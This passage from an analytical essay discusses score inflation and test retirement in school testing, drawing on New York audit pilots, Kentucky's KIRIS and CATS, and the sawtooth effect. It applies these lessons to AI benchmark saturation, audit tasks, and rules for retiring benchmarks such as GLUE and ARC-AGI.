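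The three pilots included 25 test forms, each with its own sample of pupils. The researchers kept 13 for their main analysis and excluded the other 12 because the gap between the two sets of questions had a reliability below 0.05, on a scale where 0 is pure noise and 1 is perfect. That threshold is very low, so even the results they kept are imprecise.

In fourth grade, pupils just below the mark had a significantly larger gap than other pupils on all seven remaining forms. On six of those forms, a result that strong would occur by chance alone less than once in 1,000 times. In pilot C, poor pupils also had a larger gap, but the effect was about a third as large as that of being just below the mark.

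Only two seventh-grade forms remained, and both showed the expected pattern for pupils just below the mark. For eighth grade, in pilot B, the gap was larger on one form but essentially absent on the other, while pilot A's two forms showed no clear pattern.

Several features of the pilots made inflation harder to find. The comparison detects only differences in inflation between groups. If coaching had raised one group's score by 10 points and the other's by 7, the comparison would show at most 3 points. Four audit questions give a very rough measure of each pupil, and some may have been too similar to the ordinary questions. If teachers had happened to prepare pupils for some of the audit questions, that would also have hidden inflation.

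The eighth-grade form in pilot C suggests another reason why an audit may find nothing. Pupils did almost as well on its audit questions as on the others. The researchers thought the state might have made the ordinary questions less predictable too, so that the two kinds differed little. A small gap could therefore mean that the test had improved or that the audit had failed, and it was impossible to tell which from these data.

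Excluding 12 of 25 forms also weakens the evidence, although the researchers excluded them because they were noisy, not because they contradicted the theory. Most of the excluded forms showed some sign of a larger gap for pupils just below the mark, or for groups with many such pupils. The method can probably detect inflation in some settings, but the pilots don't provide a way to correct a published score.

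### A possible version for AI

The school research didn't test AI models, so applying it to a coding benchmark is an inference. Such a benchmark could include ordinary tasks based on GitHub issues and audit tasks that require similar repairs but present them differently. For example, a model might have to find a bug from a customer's complaint and a log file. Other audit tasks could cover work that the benchmark usually omits, such as improving a program's speed. Where possible, each audit task should be paired with an ordinary task that requires similar programming skill.

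AI researchers have a major advantage over schools, because they can give new audit questions to old models. They could use models that predate the benchmark to measure how hard the audit tasks are compared with the ordinary ones, even if the benchmark's owner adds the audit years later.

Suppose such models solve 40% of the ordinary tasks and 35% of the audit tasks. The Rasch model then predicts that a new model that solves 80% of the ordinary tasks will solve about 76% of the audit tasks. If it solves only 60% of them, the 16-point shortfall may be a sign of narrow preparation. The standard error of the audit score would be about 5 points with 100 audit tasks, compared with about 24 points with four, as in pilot B.

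A shortfall could have other causes. For instance, old and new models may differ in how well they read log files for reasons unrelated to benchmark preparation. Using several old models and many kinds of audit task would help. Testers could also compare developers that advertise their benchmark scores with developers that don't, much as the New York researchers compared pupils near the proficiency mark with others. But there are few developers, so this comparison would be much less precise than one with thousands of pupils.

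An independent organisation would need to write the audit tasks, keep them secret, use the same harness for every model and replace the tasks regularly, since each test of a closed model could reveal them to its developer. Publishing the ordinary and audit scores separately would let readers see any gap between them, but publishing the scores after every trial run would help developers tune their models to both sets of tasks.

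## When and how to retire a test

Refreshing, hiding and auditing questions can keep a test useful for longer. Most owners still replace their tests eventually, because the subject changes, the best scores bunch together, or people stop trusting the results. American schools have changed tests so often that researchers have a name, the "sawtooth effect", for the way scores drop when a new test is introduced and then rise as schools get used to it.

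### The sawtooth

Publishers of commercial school tests bring out new editions every several years, with new questions and new norms. When a state or district moved to a new test, its average score often fell sharply, climbed for several years, and fell again at the next change. In the district that researchers audited in 1990, for example, maths scores fell by about half a school year when the test changed and recovered within three years. Robert Linn, who had followed up Cannell's survey, described this sawtooth pattern in 1990 and again in a widely cited paper in 2000.

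State-designed tests go through a similar cycle. Hoff (2000), in *Testing's Ups and Downs Predictable*, reports that scores typically start low, rise quickly for a couple of years, level off and then slip. Washington had just finished its third year of testing, and the share of fourth-graders who met its maths standard had risen from 21.4% to 37.3%. In Maryland, the pass rate had risen from 31.7% in 1993 to 44.1% in 1998, then dipped in 1999. Maryland's test included experiments and essays, and the state's school superintendent considered it worth teaching to. Koretz thought its first scores were low partly because teachers found some tasks hard to explain to pupils, which they had learned to do by the second year. Linn told Hoff that policymakers get impatient once scores decline and look for a new test, which starts the cycle again.

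The fall at a change of test is not a direct measure of inflation. If $h$ is the inflation in the old scores and $u$ is the number of points that pupils lose because the new test is unfamiliar, then for two equally hard tests

$$\text{fall}=h+u.$$

A fall of 20 points could be all inflation, all unfamiliarity or any mixture.

The recovery in scores is also hard to interpret. Newton, in *What is the Sawtooth Effect?*, a report for England's exams regulator Ofqual, considers several explanations. Teachers may coach pupils for the new test, neglect topics it seldom covers, or get better at teaching the new material. If a maths test drops calculus and adds statistics, pupils will learn more statistics and less calculus over the next few years. Their scores will rise because they have learned the new material, but they won't necessarily know more mathematics overall.

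### An allowance that became permanent

When a syllabus changes, English exam boards try to keep grades from falling. They lower the marks needed for each grade so that the first pupils to take the new course get about the same grades, as a group, as they would have got on the old one. This is fair to those pupils, who did not choose to go first.

But examiners can keep making the allowance after pupils stop needing it. Newton describes the assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt's suggestion that this happened with a new maths syllabus in 1986. Pollitt suggested that the examiners accepted weaker work that year because the content was unfamiliar, then matched the 1987 standard to the 1986 one and forgot about the allowance. Suppose an A normally needs 60 marks, but pupils lose 6 marks in the first year because the syllabus is unfamiliar, so the examiners set the boundary at 54. If they keep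 it there after teachers have got used to the syllabus, pupils can get an A with work 6 marks below the normal standard.

Something similar may have happened with the GCSE, the exam that English and Welsh pupils take at about 16. Between 1988, the exam's first year, and 1994, the share of results at grade C or above rose from 44% to 58% in English. In maths, it rose from 37% to 47% by 1993. Newton doubts that attainment rose as much as grades did, but does not estimate how much of the rise was real.

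Matching a new test's grades to the old test's also carries over any inflation. If coaching had raised the old grades, the new ones start out just as inflated, and the public never sees the drop that might have made people suspicious.

### Kentucky changes its test

Kentucky introduced its KIRIS test in 1992 and set a goal of bringing every pupil up to "proficient" within 20 years. In April 1998 the governor signed a law replacing it with the Commonwealth Accountability Testing System, or CATS. *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers* (White, 1997) had reported four months earlier that results were rising in every subject at every level of school, so low scores were not the reason for the change.

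People also complained that KIRIS scores couldn't show how pupils compared with the rest of the country, and researchers considered the scores too inaccurate to use for rewarding and punishing schools. Many people thought the state education department had managed the test badly. *Ky. Bids KIRIS Farewell, Ushers In New Test* (White, 1998) reports that its replacement, CATS, had to include a nationally normed section, require less writing and provide scores for individual pupils, and that rewards would go to schools instead of teachers. These changes addressed the complaints but did little to make the questions less predictable. One senator who had wanted a commercial test said the state could end up with something close to KIRIS under a different name.

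The change also interrupted the record of progress. *Test Dilemma* (Hoff, 2001) compares the last KIRIS results with CATS results under the standards Kentucky was then considering.

| Share of pupils proficient in reading | KIRIS, 1998 | CATS, 2000 |
|---|---|---|
| Elementary school | 31% | 52% |
| High school | 26% | 21% |

These figures could not show how much pupils had improved since 1998, because the standards had changed. Read as a trend, they would mean that young children had improved enormously while teenagers had got worse. An adviser to the state thought instead that officials had set the old KIRIS standards badly. About 1,650 teachers had worked on the new standards, which may well have been better, but officials could only look for clues about pupils' progress in other tests, such as NAEP.

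Some experts thought updating a test was worth losing the trend line. Andrew Porter, who advised Kentucky, told Hoff that he would choose what was best for children over a consistent trend line. Matthew Gandal of Achieve, a coalition of governors and business leaders, also wanted states to update their tests, but expected that few would have to lose their trends.

CATS didn't last either. In 2008 lawmakers considered a bill to replace it, and Zehr reported a warning that this would disrupt the state's data again. A year later CATS was defunct, and three education groups were planning a yearly progress index to fill the gap, according to Hatton (2009). Lewis County Schools' *Unbridled Learning* explains that a new system arrived in the 2011–12 school year. Kentucky therefore ended its original 20-year period on its third testing system.

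There seems to be no published audit of CATS like RAND's audit of KIRIS, so we can't tell from Kentucky whether replacing KIRIS reduced score inflation. The audited district provides better evidence, because by the new test's fourth year, its scores also overstated how much maths pupils knew. Replacing a test removes inflation that depends on the old questions and formats, but schools can inflate scores again within a few years unless something else changes.

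### An index of saturation

Owners of AI benchmarks usually change them because the best models have become hard to tell apart. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured how common this is. They reviewed 61 technical reports and similar documents from major developers and searched for widely cited benchmarks. They kept text-only benchmarks with clear scoring and recent results, and added some to fill gaps, such as tests in languages other than English. A team of 23 researchers then recorded the properties of the resulting 60 benchmarks.

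For each benchmark, the study compares the best model's score, $s_1$, with the fifth-best model's score, $s_5$. If the benchmark has $n$ items, the estimated standard error of the gap is

$$SE=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt n}}.$$

The usual formula divides by $n$. Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of $n$ as an "effective" test size, because a few benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items would otherwise have had almost no error at all. Dividing the gap by its standard error gives $R$, and the saturation index is

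$$S=e^{-R^2},\qquad R=\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE}.$$

The index is 1 when the five models have identical scores and approaches 0 as the gap grows. The study counts 0.7 or more as high saturation and 0.9 or more as very high.

Suppose the best model scores 90% and the fifth-best scores 87%. With 10,000 items, the effective size is 100 and the standard error is 4.5 points, so $R$ is 0.67 and the index is 0.64, which counts as moderate saturation. With the same scores on 400 items, the effective size is 20, the standard error is 10.1 points, and the index is 0.92, which counts as very high saturation.

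By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were highly saturated, including 14 in the top category. MATH-500 scored 0.92, with its top five models between 98.2% and 99.2%. Humanity's Last Exam scored 0.22, because its top five were spread over 11.4 points.

Akhtar and colleagues found no clear benefit from several features that designers might expect to prolong a benchmark's life. Saturation was similar on private and public benchmarks, and on multiple-choice and open-ended ones. Multilingual benchmarks looked less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks written by experts held up better than others of similar age. The researchers conclude that age and test size predict saturation best, and they recommend larger tests, regular updates and retirement plans made in advance.

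### How much the study can support

The finding about test size is partly built into the index. A larger $n$ gives a smaller standard error and so a lower index, even if the models' scores are the same. The advice to use more items is still sound, because more items measure small differences better. But the study can't show that scores on large benchmarks take longer to converge. To show that, researchers would have to compare the gaps between scores without dividing them by a standard error that depends on test size.

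The square root also strongly affects the labels. This table recalculates the 90% and 87% example with three definitions of effective size, all tested in the study on its own data.

| Effective size of a test with $n$ items | Index with 400 items | Index with 10,000 items |
|---|---|---|
| 1, which ignores the number of items | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| $\sqrt n$, the study's main choice | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| $n$, the usual formula | 0.17 | Almost 0 |

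With 10,000 items, a 3-point gap is more than six standard errors wide by the usual formula, so the models are distinguishable, yet the study's index puts the benchmark close to the threshold for high saturation. Only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same category, out of the index's five, when Akhtar and colleagues switched to the usual formula, and 23% did when they ignored test size. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with rank correlations of about 0.9. The index is therefore reasonably good for finding the most saturated benchmarks in a group, but the "nearly half" figure can't be generalized to all AI benchmarks.

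The evidence on secrecy is even thinner, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. The study found no advantage for private benchmarks, but it could easily have missed one. If 50% of public benchmarks were saturated and secrecy cut that rate to 25%, a large benefit, there would still be a 26% chance of finding at least half of the four private benchmarks saturated.

Another purpose of secrecy is to prevent memorisation. If every leading model scores 98% on a private benchmark, the test can no longer rank them, but the scores are better evidence of ability than the same scores on questions that have been online for years.

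The evidence on whether older benchmarks are more saturated is mixed. Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, but the upward trend in the saturation index was not statistically significant. Age did predict saturation in a larger analysis that accounted for several benchmark properties at once.

An index like this is also a poor trigger for retirement by itself. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation, when the top models' scores are close together near a benchmark's ceiling, from stagnation, when they are close together further down. But they treat the best score so far as the ceiling, so the index can be high in either case. LiveBench's index was 0.99 although its best models scored only about 79%. The problem is worse for a very hard new benchmark, which an owner relying on the index alone would retire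 as soon as it came out. If the best model scores 0.5% and the fifth scores 0.1% on 100 items, the index is 0.97.

### How AI benchmarks have ended

AI researchers have replaced popular benchmarks in several ways, and some preserved more of the old record than others.

| Benchmark or index | What replaced it | What connected old and new |
|---|---|---|
| GLUE, 2018 | SuperGLUE, 2019 | Two shared tasks and some of the same models |
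| Open LLM Leaderboard, 2023 | A harder version in 2024, which closed in 2025 | Leading models retested on the new version |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | New versions, with the fifth out by October 2026 | Some shared benchmarks, and models tested on both versions |
| MLPerf Training | New tasks in scheduled rounds | Other tasks that stayed the same |
| ARC-AGI, 2019 | New versions in 2025 and 2026 | Models tested on more than one version |

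GLUE was a set of nine language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Within about a year, the best models outscored ordinary people who had tried it. Largely the same team then released SuperGLUE, which kept the two hardest GLUE tasks and added six others. The team's best early baseline scored nearly 20 points below people, but models from Microsoft and Google passed the human score in January 2021, about 20 months after SuperGLUE's release.

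Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran the Open LLM Leaderboard for models that anyone can download. By 2024 many of these models had nearly reached human scores on some of its tests, and some showed signs of contamination. The company replaced all six tests and retested the major models so readers could see where each stood on the new scale. In March 2025 it closed the leaderboard. The team said models had changed and an outdated ranking could encourage developers to improve the wrong things. A retired test doesn't always need a successor, particularly if other organisations already measure the same abilities better.

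Artificial Analysis changes the benchmarks in its index as they become too easy. When version 4 replaced version 3 in January 2026, the company dropped three older tests and the top score fell from about 73 to about 50. Lambert was already reviewing version 5 that October. A buyer who compared scores from different versions could easily think models had become worse.

MLPerf, the set of computing-speed tests, has the most orderly system for retiring tasks, with rounds at regular intervals. In 2025 its consortium replaced the task of training a GPT-3-sized model with that of training a newer Llama model in one round, and replaced two more tasks in the next. A speed test has no maximum score, so its tasks rarely saturate in the usual sense, but they become outdated because customers stop training such models. A regular timetable makes it harder for one company to have a task removed just after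 losing on it, and replacing a few tasks at a time leaves the series of results on the other tasks unbroken.

### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has had to change faster and faster. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first version in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. No model came close to mastering it until five years later, in December 2024, when a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% using a very large amount of computation.

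The second version of ARC-AGI came out in March 2025 with harder puzzles. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported that o3 scored 3%. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, so this version lasted about 20 months.

The third version, from March 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small interactive worlds where the player has to work out the goal and the rules. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that people could solve every world, while leading models scored under 1%. Eight months later GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100%, a result the foundation verified.

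Astra got that score with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard harness it scored 70.3%, as Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, and its rival Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. Whether ARC-AGI-3 is ready for retirement depends on what people want to know. It is no longer needed to find out whether an AI system can solve these worlds at all. But the standard version still separates the two leading models by almost 9 points, with Astra behind, which a reader who had seen the 100% might not expect.

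Scores were probably very low at launch because the models were weak at this kind of problem and because they and their developers were unfamiliar with it. Low scores have the same two causes when a school changes its test. The rise from under 1% to at least 70% on the standard harness is large enough that much of it probably reflects real progress. But the scores alone don't show how much came from a general improvement in reasoning and how much from practice with interactive puzzles. The foundation could learn more by giving the same models a different kind of interactive task.

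ARC-AGI's history also weakens one of Akhtar and colleagues' examples. They cite ARC-AGI as an expert-written benchmark that remained unsaturated despite long exposure. That fairly described their data, but models have since mastered the first two versions. Expert design may have delayed saturation without preventing it.

### Keeping an old test as a minimum standard

A benchmark that can't rank the best models may still identify a bad one. Almost everyone who has driven for ten years could pass a driving test, but the test is still useful because it stops people who can't drive safely. A company could run an easy benchmark on every new version of its model and investigate if the score falls.

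Google researchers made a benchmark for this purpose in November 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) collected 544 questions that are easy for people, starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of them correctly on a single try, so the exam was already saturated by the usual standard.

The researchers then counted a question as correct only if the model got it right consistently, over repeated tries and in closely related versions. The average for the same five models fell to 86%. A small error rate can grow this much over repeated tries. If a model has a 97% chance of answering correctly on each try, and the tries are independent, it will get five in a row right only 86% of the time. Real errors are not independent, because some questions are much harder for a model than others. Visual perception accounted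 for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with those questions than with text.

Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the most a model can do and hide its basic failures. This matters to a company that wants to use a model unsupervised. If the model handles 10,000 simple requests a day, a 3% failure rate means 300 mistakes, even if the same model can prove theorems. But the exam doesn't provide that failure rate, because its questions come from known weak spots rather than a random sample of easy requests. A model may do better or worse on a particular company's work.

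An old public benchmark is less suitable as a minimum standard, because models may have memorised it. If a modern model fails grade-school maths, that still probably indicates a fault in the model or the harness. But a high score is weak evidence of ability, because a model that had become worse at maths might still remember the answers. Kelly and colleagues' method of asking related versions of each question reduces this problem, and owners of retired benchmarks could use it too.

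Anyone who keeps an old test for this purpose should stop publishing a ranking. Readers who see one model listed at 97.8% and another at 97.1% may conclude that the first is better, which the test can no longer show. It would be more useful to report whether each model met a pass mark, with details of any failures.

### What a retirement rule needs

School tests and AI benchmarks have often ended when their owners lost patience or public pressure became too strong. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that creators plan a benchmark's retirement from the start. It also distinguishes full retirement from partial retirement, in which the owner repairs or removes the bad parts. For example, Gema and colleagues found errors in 57% of the MMLU virology questions they examined, far above the rate for the whole benchmark. Removing the virology section would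 have made more sense than abandoning MMLU entirely.

A retirement rule first needs a trigger. San Joaquin and colleagues list seven reasons to act, including saturation, contamination, wrong answers and tasks that no longer matter. They deliberately set no thresholds and compare their list to case law, which develops through precedent. That is sensible because benchmarks differ so much, but it lets an owner delay for as long as a benchmark brings good publicity. The owner of a particular benchmark can set more definite triggers. It could promise a review whenever the top five models stay within the margin of error for two rounds in a row and the best score is within 5 points of the ceiling, after allowing for faulty items. It could also promise one whenever an audit finds that a large part of a gain does not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. Requiring a review instead of automatic retirement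 gives the owner a chance to find out whether the problem is only a bad harness.

Second, the old and new tests need to overlap for a period so that analysts can link their scores. Kentucky could have given KIRIS to 1,000 randomly chosen pupils and CATS to another 1,000 in the same spring. The standard error of the difference between the two proficiency rates would have been about 2 points, precise enough to show how much of a 21-point jump came from the change of test.

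When the old and new tests overlap, pupils may have prepared only for the old one. Matching the two scales so that average scores stay the same then carries the old test's score inflation into the new one, as can happen with English grades. Audits can help estimate the error. AI researchers can also link the benchmarks through models older than both, if those models don't score close to zero. They should do this before developers withdraw the old models.

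Overlap is also easier when nobody depends on one number. Linn (2001), in *Assessments and Accountability (Condensed version)*, advised policymakers to use several indicators rather than rely only on a single test, mainly to protect against misleading gains. Having several indicators also helps when a test is retired. If officials or buyers follow four measures and replace one at a time, the other three still show a continuous trend.

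The rule also has to specify who decides. An owner may keep a failing benchmark because it brings attention, and San Joaquin and colleagues point out that developers have little reason to give up one that makes their models look good. A developer that withdraws a test on which it competes, as OpenAI did with two versions of SWE-bench, can be suspected of acting out of self-interest even if the evidence against the test is strong. A small panel without a financial interest in the rankings would be more credible. It should publish its reasons and explain how to read the old scores. San Joaquin and colleagues also want a contact person, a deadline for resolving disputes and a right of appeal that could lead to repairing the benchmark instead of fully withdrawing it.

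Many benchmarks have no active owner to retire them. San Joaquin and colleagues suggest that governments, industry groups or public-interest organisations keep lists of benchmarks that people should no longer use for particular purposes. In their plan for the European Union, the EU's AI Office would keep such a list for safety-critical tests, and companies selling models there would have to update their documentation by a set date. The list would be useful even without legal force, since buyers could check it before trusting a score. But the office would need enough experts to review the evidence, and a mistake could discredit a sound test across the EU.

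Finally, the owner needs to archive the questions, the answer key, the grading code, every version of the harness, each model's answer to each question and the dates of any changes. Researchers could then correct an old score if somebody later found a faulty item. Publishing everything at retirement would let outsiders check the record, but it would also put the questions into the training data of future models. A good compromise is to publish most of the questions and keep a random sample secret from everyone except approved researchers. The 1990 audit was possible because the researchers could still give pupils Test C four years after the district had last used it.
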